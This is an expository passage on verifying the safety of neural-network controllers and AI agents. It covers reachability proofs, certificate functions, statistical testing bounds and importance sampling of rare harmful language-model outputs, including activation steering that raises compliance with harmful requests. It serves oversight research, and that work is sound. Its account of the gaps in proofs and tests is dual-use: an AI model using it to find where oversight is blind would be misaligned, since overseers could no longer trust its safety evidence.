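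The collisions are firmer results than the proof, because anyone can replay them with the original networks, while the proof covers only the rounded system. To rely on the proof, an operator would have to install the rounding as well, which usually makes a controller perform slightly worse. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that each fly at 1,200 feet per second and approach head-on cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so the proof doesn't exclude a collision between two checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

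They also compared the search with random simulation. Under their own assumptions, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the earlier certification work. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the batches averaged 17 collisions each. With the vertical distance changing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 batches had none. The fastest aircraft in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, less than half the speed of the fastest one the backward search found.

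### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that an agent is safe for its first hundred steps does not cover later steps. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) removes this time limit by computing the set of reachable states for each step until a step adds no new states. If the set for one step lies entirely within the union of the earlier sets, that union is an invariant, and if it contains no unsafe state, the agent is safe in the model at every step.

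Whether the computation ever stops depends on the shape of the enclosing sets. In one task, an agent controls a car that follows another on a straight road. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and every tenth of a second the agent either accelerates or brakes. Boxes limit each car's position separately rather than the distance between the cars, so they soon include crashes.

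Octagons also limit sums and differences of the variables, which is enough to exclude the crashes. But they include the cars' positions on the road, which keep increasing, so no set ever fits inside the earlier ones. The researchers therefore designed a shape that limits the distance, the speeds and the acceleration but ignores the position on the road, which allows the computation to stop.

Bacci and colleagues allowed 300 seconds to verify each agent. They proved safety for all 11 agents trained to keep a ball bouncing and for 20 of the 22 car-following agents. When the measured distance could be wrong by up to 0.05 metres and the measured speed by up to 0.05 metres per second, they proved safety for only five of the car-following agents. The other 17 may be unsafe, or the method may have needed more time or precision.

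The third task was to balance a pole on a cart, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, like the pole-balancing network that nobody can usefully restate as rules. The method proved three of six agents safe, meaning that the pole never tilts by more than 12 degrees, in a model with time steps of 0.02 seconds, and four of six with steps of 0.001 seconds. The proofs place no limit on the cart's position, so they would also hold for an agent whose cart runs off the end of a real track.

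### Bounds on the chance of failure

When the environment is partly random, some unlikely sequence of events may lead to an accident under any reasonable policy. Reachability analysis then shows only that an accident is possible, while *probabilistic model checking* bounds its probability.

Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, applied it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and in this version each has five hidden layers of 25 units.

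The method divides all situations into small cells. For each cell, a verifier lists every advisory that the network could give somewhere inside it. The program then works backwards from collisions, which have a probability of 1, to calculate an upper bound on the probability of a collision for every cell. It uses the worst advisory on the list and the worst cell that each random outcome could lead to. For example, suppose an advisory has three possible outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they lead to have bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2. The advisory's bound is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.051. If the verifier can't rule out another advisory with a bound of 0.08, the cell's bound is 0.08.

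The bound is useful only if the cells are small enough. In a test with the intruder descending at a fixed 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1, which holds for any policy. With 2.3 million cells the bound was 0.372, and with 12 million it was 0.0268. The program split cells mainly where the probabilities varied most. Using small cells everywhere would have required 236 million.

Sydney Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every situation in which the aircraft are 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The computation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The result depends on the probabilities in the environment model. They assumed, for example, that the aircraft responds to an advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

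*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended this kind of analysis to policies that choose their actions at random, as language models usually do when picking the next word. For each region of states, the program computes a range for the probability of each action and assumes the worst values in that range. Within three hours, it could look 20 steps ahead for a bouncing ball, seven for car following and six for an inverted pendulum. For one bouncing-ball problem, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 when the regions were boxes and 0 when they were octagons, so the 0.63 came entirely from the looseness of the boxes.

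### The tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify control systems, has a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) did on the category's 12 benchmarks, six of which are shown in the table. The number of decisions is the time horizon divided by the interval at which the controller acts.

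| Benchmark | Hidden layers of the controller | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 5 of 20 units | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Steering a simple car | 1 of 500 units | 50 | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor altitude | 3 of 64 units | 50 | Two tools proved it |
| Driving round an obstacle | 2 of 64 units | 30 | All four tools proved it for at least one of two controllers |
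| VerticalCAS | 5 of 20 units in each of 9 networks | 10 | Proofs for some starting conditions, counterexamples for others |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 units | 40 | No tool settled it |

The tools also settled five of the other six benchmarks, two of them with counterexamples for at least one controller. The exception was a cart-pole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and must be steady from the eighth second to the tenth. CORA proved this only for a starting region with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. In the docking benchmark, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, which relates speed to distance by a nonlinear formula. The tools solved almost exactly the same problems as in 2025.

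The VerticalCAS results depend heavily on the environment model. The benchmark lets the pilot choose among several accelerations after most advisories, but the tools that attempted it examined only one or two fixed ways of choosing. For one starting descent rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation for a pilot who always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The property requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically during the first 10 of the 25 seconds before they meet, so a violation doesn't mean they have collided.

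Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it much easier to verify. In the obstacle benchmark, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for one trained in the standard way.

### Compared with the networks behind AI agents

No ARCH-COMP controller has more than a thousand units or more than 12 inputs. The docking controller has about 68,000 weights. A language model with ten billion weights, small by current standards, has about 150,000 times as many.

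Network size is only part of the difficulty. Verifiers have proved facts about single decisions of a network with 138 million parameters, and Bak and Tran's method doesn't depend on network size. But the method has to run the network on every rounded input that could matter, which is feasible because each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. A language model that takes 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible inputs.

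The time horizon is also much longer. An agent built on a language model makes a decision with every word or part of a word it produces, so a single task can involve many thousands of decisions, each of which becomes part of its later input. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the network design behind these models, among the field's open problems. Transformers combine the parts of their input by an operation called attention, which, unlike a ReLU network, isn't piecewise linear. For policies with a memory, the overseer also has to work out which histories could occur, and existing methods tend to include impossible ones.

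All the proofs in this section also rely on equations for the motion of cars, aircraft, carts and other physical systems. Nobody has comparable equations for the people, websites and programs that a software agent deals with, so we could not work out which states such an agent can reach even with unlimited computing power.

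## Certificate functions trained alongside the policy

Errors build up from step to step in reachability analysis. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automatic drug-delivery system, gives this as the reason such tools usually give guarantees only for a limited time. An overseer can avoid the build-up with a function that assigns a number to every state. If no step of the closed loop can raise this number, and every unsafe state has a higher number than every starting state, then the agent never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

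Control engineers call such a function a *certificate function*. As with the agent on the line, the proof needs only a limit on what one step can do, whichever action the policy takes. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn that a certificate function, despite its name, may not be quick to check. The condition has to hold at every state in a region, and proving this usually requires the same branch and bound that verifiers use for single decisions.

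### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* proves stability, which means that the agent settles at a chosen goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a version for systems that move in discrete steps. Let x* be the goal state, S a region around it, and x′ the state one step after x. A function V is a Lyapunov function on S if

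- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S, and
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed positive number.

The third condition makes V shrink by at least a fraction κ at every step. Yang and colleagues choose a box around the goal and let S contain the states in the box where V is below a threshold ρ. They also require that no step from S leaves the box. S is an invariant because the next state stays in the box and its V stays below ρ. If S contains no unsafe state, V proves safety as well as stability.

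Suppose an agent's state is a single number x, and its next state is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the agent's action. If the agent does nothing, x moves 20% further from zero at every step. All the overseer knows about the policy is that u lies between −1.0x and −0.4x for x from −1 to 1.

1. For x from 0 to 1, x′ is at least 1.2x − 1.0x = 0.2x and at most 1.2x − 0.4x = 0.8x.
2. For negative x the signs are reversed, so |x′| ≤ 0.8|x| in both cases.
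3. Let V(x) = x². Then V(x′) ≤ 0.64x² = 0.64V(x).

So V shrinks to at most 0.64 of its previous value at each step, which makes it a Lyapunov function with κ = 0.36. An agent that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range, and after ten steps it is within 0.11 of zero.

A network verifier can establish the two limits by bounding p(x) + 0.4x and p(x) + x for x from 0 to 1, where p is the policy. The difficult point is x = 0, where the limits meet and the action must be exactly 0. A trained network almost never outputs exactly 0, so Yang and colleagues define the policy as the network's output minus its output at the goal state.

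The same division of labour works for more realistic systems. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE, which researchers have demonstrated on airborne collision avoidance. The theorem prover KeYmaera X first proves that a range of control actions is safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then only needs to prove that the network's actions stay in that range, and any network that passes has the same guarantee.

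### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* proves that the agent never enters the unsafe set, without requiring it to settle anywhere. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state the conditions for a system that moves continuously:

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
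- Wherever B(x) = 0, the motion of the system makes B fall.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the agent would have to pass through a state where B is zero and not falling, and the third condition rules out such states. That condition applies only at the boundary, where B is zero, so the policy can do anything in the interior. In a system with discrete steps, the agent could jump over the boundary, so the third condition has to be stronger: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

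The agent with momentum, which couldn't stop in time when it reached 9 at a speed of 5, shows what a barrier function has to capture. Suppose its speed v is a whole number, and each action changes v by −1, 0 or 1 before the agent moves by v. If it brakes all the way from speed v, it travels another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. For the limit at 10, we can therefore use

B(x, v) = x + v(v − 1)/2 − 10 for v ≥ 0, and x − 10 for v < 0.

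When the agent is moving to the right, B is the distance by which it would overshoot if it started braking now. At position 9 and speed 5, B is 9, so the agent cannot avoid leaving the safe range. At position 4 and speed 4, B is 0, because braking takes the agent to 7, then 9, then 10, where it stops. The overseer has to prove that from any state with B ≤ 0, the policy never chooses an action that makes B positive. A mirrored function covers the limit at −10.

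Many researchers use a weaker certificate, the *control barrier function*, which requires only that some available action keeps the agent inside the region. It proves only that a safe policy exists, and engineers use it to build filters that override an agent's unsafe actions.

### Supermartingales

In a random environment, a *supermartingale* gives a bound on the probability of failure. The term comes from probability theory and means a random quantity that never rises on average. A function V bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set if

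- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x, and
- from every state x outside the unsafe set, the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(x).

The probability that the agent ever reaches the unsafe set is then at most the value of V where it starts.

Suppose V starts at 0.05 and each run stops when it enters the unsafe set. Since V never rises on average, its average after any number of steps is at most 0.05. Let q be the probability that the agent has entered the unsafe set by then. V is at least 1 in the runs that have entered it and at least 0 in the others, so the average is at least q, and q is therefore at most 0.05. This holds for any number of steps, so the chance of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most 5%. If V could be negative, negative values in the safe runs could offset the values in the unsafe ones, and the argument would fail.

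For example, an agent starts at position 5 and moves one place left or right at each step, and position 10 is unsafe. The overseer knows only that the chance of a step to the right is never more than 1/3. Let V(x) = 2^(x − 10), which is 1 at position 10. A step to the right doubles V and a step to the left halves it, so the average of V after one step is at most (1/3)(2V) + (2/3)(V/2) = V. At the start V is 1/32, so the agent reaches position 10 with a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3.1%.

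If the chance of a step to the right is always exactly 1/3 and the line has no left end, the bound of 3.1% is exact. If the chance is 1/4, the bound still holds but is loose, because the true probability of failure is only about 0.4%. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the true probability is the lowest value any such function can take, so a valid function never understates the risk.

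In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger property, that with probability at least ρ the agent reaches a target without first entering the unsafe set. V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe set. For ρ = 0.95, these bounds are 1 and 20, and dividing both by 20 gives the 0.05 and 1 of the first example. V must also fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the target. Because V can't be negative, it can't keep falling forever, so the agent can't wander indefinitely.

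### The training loop

Engineers traditionally designed certificate functions by hand, often from a system's physical energy, or searched for them among polynomials. In much recent work, the function is a neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses the term *neural proof* for a proof rule, such as one of the three lists of conditions above, together with a trained network that satisfies it.

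The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Researchers start with a policy, often from ordinary reinforcement learning, and an untrained network for V.
2. A training program samples states and computes a loss that measures how badly V breaks the conditions at each of them. It adjusts the weights of V, and usually those of the policy too, to reduce the loss.
3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole region. If it proves them, the loop ends.
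4. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the state goes into the training data and the loop returns to step 2. If the bounds are merely too loose to decide, the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again.

Even a loss of zero in step 2 is not a proof. In the earlier example, x′ = 1.2x + u with V = x², suppose training samples the states 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the policy chooses u = −0.7x at all of them. The loss is then zero. But if the policy has a narrow spike at x = 0.55 where u = 0, the next state is 0.66, and V rises from about 0.30 to 0.44. Even a narrow spike can matter a lot, because the closed loop may lead many trajectories through the same few states.

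*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds an exact verifier to training because violations may lie outside the training data. The verifier has to check every linear piece of a ReLU network along the edge of the safe region, so *SEEV* also trains the network to have fewer pieces there, which reduces the computation needed for the proof.

The guarantee comes from the final check, so it doesn't depend on how the function was found, but a mistake in the checker can invalidate the result. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier published check, for a model aircraft with six state variables, had missed part of its region. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, report that the earlier training method no longer worked on that aircraft once the problem was fixed.

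A full check in every round takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues instead search for violations during training by following the slope of the loss, which takes less computation, and run the full proof only once, at the end. Shi and colleagues put the verifier's bounds into the loss. The training program divides the region into boxes, computes a guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each box, and splits the boxes it can't yet prove. This makes the networks easier to verify, but for Shi and colleagues' largest system, 6% of about 20 million boxes still had no proof when training ended, and a separate verifier had to settle them.

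Kranzlmüller and colleagues designed a loss for training barrier functions, where a loss of zero proves that the barrier function B is valid. The loss penalises B if the lowest value it could take in the unsafe set isn't above zero, or if the highest value it could take in the starting set is above zero. The method also encloses the whole boundary where B is zero in small pieces and penalises any piece where B might not be falling. These bounds hold for whole sets of states, so no states between samples go unchecked.

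If the loop changes the policy, the proof applies to the changed policy, not the original. An overseer judging a policy already in use must therefore keep it fixed. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) notes that the same loop can do this if it trains only the certificate. Finding a certificate is then harder, because the loop can no longer repair the policy where it breaks a condition.

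### What researchers have certified

Shi and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together. The table shows four of their systems. The third column gives the certified region's share of the box they examined, calculated from their reported volumes. The last column gives the time for the final check, which starts from the boxes left over from training.

| System | State variables | Share of the box certified | Training time | Final check |
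|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, with a strong motor | 2 | 88% | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 8% | 49 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1% | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds |
| The same kind of drone, steering by lidar | 8 | 0.1% | 2 hours | 0.8 hours |

The lidar drone's controller has to estimate the drone's position and speed, and the state includes the errors in these estimates. Yang and colleagues were the first to certify a neural controller for this system, and their check took 8.9 hours. Shi and colleagues certified a region 164 times as large in less than a tenth of the time. Without the boxes from training, however, their check hadn't finished after 12 hours.

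The percentages shrink partly because of geometry. In eight dimensions, a box with sides 43% as long as the original has only about 0.1% of its volume. The certified regions are therefore not as tiny as the percentages suggest, but a state chosen at random from the original box still has about a one in a thousand chance of being covered.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, concentrated on checking barrier functions. They divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and use linear bounds on the barrier network, its gradient and the equations of motion to prove the conditions or find a violation in each piece. If they can do neither, they split the piece in two. They proved all six of their learned functions valid on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics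 card. The proofs took from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes, and the slowest required about three million pieces.

An older general-purpose solver, dReal, took 635 and 1,820 seconds to check two functions that the new method settled in under six seconds each. dReal timed out on two more. One of Vertovec and colleagues' systems is a pole on a cart, and the check covers positions up to 2.4 metres from the centre, speeds up to 3 metres per second and tilts up to 30 degrees. Because the functions are control barrier functions, the proof for the cart shows that a safe push is always available, but not that any particular controller will make it.

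Badings and colleagues used supermartingales to certify policies on four systems with two state variables. Each policy was certified to reach the target safely with a probability of at least 99.9999%, and the whole loop took between 42 seconds and about three minutes on average. To certify such a high probability, an ordinary certificate has to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. The verifier relies on a limit on the certificate's steepness between grid points, so a function this steep requires an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead trained the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14. In one example, this allowed a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

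With three state variables, the method certified one system at 99.9999% in about seven and a half minutes. For another system, a planar robot, it reached 99.99% but did not reliably reach 99.9999% within the half-hour limit. With four variables, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in five of ten runs.

### The region and the model

A certificate doesn't cover states outside the certified region, where the policy may be safe or may crash at once. The size of the region depends on the method as well as the policy. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables where x′ = x + 0.1u, the policy is u = −x, and each variable lies between −1 and 1. Every step shrinks the state by 10%, so the whole square is invariant. Earlier methods could certify only the largest circle inside the square, about 79% of its area, because they required the region to have the shape of a level set of V.

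Certification can also succeed trivially, because a function that is large almost everywhere satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on a tiny region. The overseer should therefore check that the certified region includes every state the agent will start from. Shi and colleagues add a term to their loss to prevent trivial certificates.

A disturbance missing from the environment model can invalidate the proof, as wind did for the agent on the line. If wind adds up to 0.1 in either direction to each step of x′ = 1.2x + u, then |x′| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.1. At x = 0.2 the next state can be 0.26, so V = x² can grow. The agent still can't leave the interval from −1 to 1, because every step from inside it ends within 0.9 of zero, but the wind may keep it from settling closer to zero than 0.5. With wind of up to 0.3, a step from 1 can end at 1.1, outside the certified region.

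An error in the equations can have the same effect. If the true factor is 1.45 instead of 1.2, an agent that always chooses u = −0.4x moves 5% further from zero at every step. An overseer can write conditions that allow for such errors, but this usually gives a smaller region or a looser bound. Yang and colleagues, who study controllers that estimate their own state, assume that the only uncertainty is about where the system starts. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the dynamics for future work.

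### High dimension

The verifier has to cover a region of states, and the number of pieces tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The final check of the lidar drone examined about 2.7 billion boxes, roughly what you would get by cutting each of its eight dimensions into 15 parts. Cutting 20 dimensions that finely would produce about 3 × 10^23 boxes. Splitting only where the bounds are loose helps a great deal, but Shi and colleagues still expect their method to fail on systems with too many dimensions. They suggest splitting on units inside the network instead, as verifiers do for large image classifiers. Yang and colleagues have so far used observations from a simulated lidar with six beams, and they name images as a next step.

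### When the search fails

A failed search for a certificate is weak evidence against the policy. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, that function is not a certificate, but another function may work for the same policy. Suppose a closed loop with two state variables moves from (x, y) to (2y, 0.1x). Two steps lead to (0.2x, 0.2y), so the state always approaches zero. The function V = x² + y² fails because the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises it from 1 to 4. But W = x² + 20y² satisfies the conditions, because after one step it is 4y² + 0.2x², a fifth of its previous value.

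The search can also fail because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, trained two policies for a simple vehicle, penalising loose bounds more strongly in one policy's loss than in the other's. The vehicle behaved almost identically under both, but the verifier computed much tighter sets for one than for the other. In another test, a policy avoided the obstacles in every simulated run, but the computed sets overlapped one of them, so the verifier could not prove the policy safe.

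Whether every safe policy has a certificate is less explored for random systems, according to Abate. In a system without randomness that moves in discrete steps, every safe policy has one. Let B be −1 on every state that the agent can reach from its starting states, and 1 on all other states. If the policy is safe, B satisfies all the conditions for a barrier function. But writing B down requires knowing every reachable state, which is the original problem. A neural network might also be unable to represent B exactly, since B jumps from −1 to 1 and may have an extremely complicated boundary.

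A simulated run from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one shows that the policy itself is unsafe, and no valid certificate can cover that starting state.

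## Evidence from testing and sampling

Testing can prove that a policy is unsafe with a single bad run, but it can't prove that a policy is safe. Enough good runs can show that the policy probably fails rarely. If an overseer queries the agent on the line at ten thousand random points between 9 and 10 and every answer is negative, she can be fairly confident that any spikes above zero cover less than about 0.03% of that stretch, because a query would probably have hit wider ones. She doesn't need the weights or a limit on how fast the policy changes, and the network can be any size.

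### What a clean record supports

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, an overseer rules out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

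If none of n runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. After 3,000 clean runs, an overseer can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If one of 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

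The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 runs would all be clean at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how likely the overseer thought a high rate was before the tests.

A low failure rate per step can still mean a high failure rate per task. An agent that fails in 0.1% of its steps has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure, so it fails in nearly two thirds of tasks of that length. An overseer who wants fewer than 1% of such tasks to fail needs a rate of about one failure in 100,000 steps. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 steps without a failure, which is 300 tasks, so counting steps instead of tasks doesn't reduce the testing she needs.

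### Independent trials, drawn like the real ones

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the test situations come from the same distribution as the real ones.

Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent trials. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each 100 times, and the policy does nearly the same thing each time it meets a given scenario. They have 3,000 clean runs but only about 30 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 0.1%. Steps within a task are also dependent, because an agent that has settled on a bad plan will keep following it. In deployment, copies of an agent can fail together even if the average failure rate is low, for example when a change to a popular website confuses all of them on the same morning.

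Tests can miss failures if real use contains situations that the tests left out. If a kind of request makes up 2% of real use, never appears in the tests, and makes the policy fail half the time, the real failure rate is at least 1%, no matter how many tests the agent passed. Similarly, if developers repair a policy after a failure and rerun the old tests, a clean result is weak evidence because the repair may work only for those cases.

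Even when both assumptions hold, the bound is an average over encounters. In the simulations of the ACAS Xu networks with changing altitude, most batches of 1.5 million encounters contained no collision. One such batch supports a claim of fewer than two collisions per million encounters, and that claim is true of the simulated encounters. But the backward search found starting positions from which a collision is certain, so a low average rate does not show that every starting position is safe.

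### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most ordinary samples are runs without a failure. *Importance sampling* instead draws samples from a different system, called the proposal, in which failures are common. To correct for the change, it weights each failure by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the proposal. The sum of these weights divided by the number of samples estimates the true failure rate.

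Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to some question with probability 0.0001, and the proposal gives the same answer with probability 0.5. Among 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the model itself, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

The proposal distribution has to make every kind of failure more common. Suppose a model gives each of two harmful answers, A and B, with probability 0.00005. The proposal gives A half the time but B only once in a million. Nearly every set of 500 samples contains no B and gives an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true rate. In the rare set with one B, that sample has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. Importance sampling is right on average, but an overseer sees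 only one estimate and cannot tell from it that B exists.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built such proposals for five language models with safety training. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added a multiple of it while the model was writing, which makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could mix the two models' word probabilities or switch to the original after the first few words. They searched over these settings on a tenth of the questions and chose the combination whose estimates varied least.

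The tests used 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Importance sampling generally matched the rates from these 10,000 samples using 10 to 20 times fewer, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

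The 74% figure for Llama depends on another model's judgment of whether each answer was harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one for 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so if its error rate is similar for all models, errors explain only a small part of Llama's figure. Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error.

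A language model also reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to trick the models being tested. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. When asked for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances, its estimated chance was 28%. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to confirm the lower figure, but the gap would be large even if that estimate were inexact. A tester who uses one wording can therefore easily miss a risk that appears when users choose another.

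Risk estimates for many requests can predict the highest risk in a larger set. If a share s of requests has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − s^n. Angell and colleagues estimated s from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well. Both groups came from the same pool, however, so the test couldn't show whether the predictions hold when users ask about something new.

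Importance sampling becomes harder as outputs get longer, because the weight of an answer is the product of one ratio for each word or part of a word. If every ratio is 10% too high, the product of 100 ratios is nearly 14,000 times too high. Handing over to the original model early avoids much of this error, because every later ratio is exactly 1. Angell and colleagues studied only single answers from models that don't reason before answering, though they describe how to extend the method to longer exchanges.

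Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tried more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, chosen so that they could work out the true probabilities independently. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method, including the training, needed on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling. The estimates are rough, falling within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs with 128 samples on the smaller of two models. The larger model had 2.6 billion weights, and the events, such as the appearance of certain words, were simple compared with an agent deleting a database.

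Both methods need the model's weights. RareTrap needs only its answers (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). It estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of likelier steps. If 10% of prompts lead to answers above some length, 10% of those lead to answers above a greater length, and 10% of those reach the length of interest, the probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. At each stage, the program generates new prompts by making small changes to those whose answers have already passed the length threshold. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers.

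RareTrap calculates a probability over prompts that it generates by turning random numbers into strings of words. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the failure gets closer. Answer length is one such score, but many harmful acts happen without any gradual signal beforehand.

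### Searching for failures in learned policies

An overseer can also give up on estimating a rate and simply look for failures. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, did this for small neural policies in tasks where an action can have several outcomes. In one task, a truck must not drive past either end of a line, and its brakes sometimes fail. Their procedure has three steps:

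1. A program runs the policy and, whenever an action has several possible outcomes, prefers those that bring the system closer to an unsafe state.
2. For each state on an unsafe run, a search checks whether any other policy could have stayed safe from there. If so, the state counts as a bug.
3. The program then looks for the *fault*, the decision that took the agent from a state where safety was still possible to one where it might no longer be.

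The agent with momentum shows why the last step is useful. When it reached position 9 at a speed of 5, it could no longer stop in time. Its mistake was to accelerate instead of braking one step earlier, at position 4 with a speed of 4.

In most tasks with random outcomes, the biased search found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes evenly. No version of the search found any in the block-stacking tasks, so it is unclear whether those policies were safe. The best algorithm identified at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, proved that this algorithm can take exponential time on some tasks. They replaced it with one that never does and is about as fast on the original tasks. These searches treat the policy as a black box, but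 they need a model of the environment to work out what other policies could have done.

A search can also find failures that a proof about a simplified model misses. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, summarised learned policies as small graphs built from recorded runs and gave the graphs to a probabilistic model checker. The checker found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. A search that focused on risky and unfamiliar states found 94 in a maze task and 86 in a navigation task. When they added a safeguard that overrides risky actions, the model checker found no violations in either task, but the search still found 63 and 57.

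These counts need some caution. The search records a violation when a learned estimate of risk passes a threshold, so some violations may be false alarms. It also alters the agent's state to reach unfamiliar ones, so others may start from states that the agent would never reach. Le and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of missing a violation, but the proof assumes that the graph covers all unsafe behaviour or flags where it begins, and that the learned estimates of risk and unfamiliarity are reliable. The gap between the model checker's results and the search's shows why an overseer can't take the assumption about the graph for granted.

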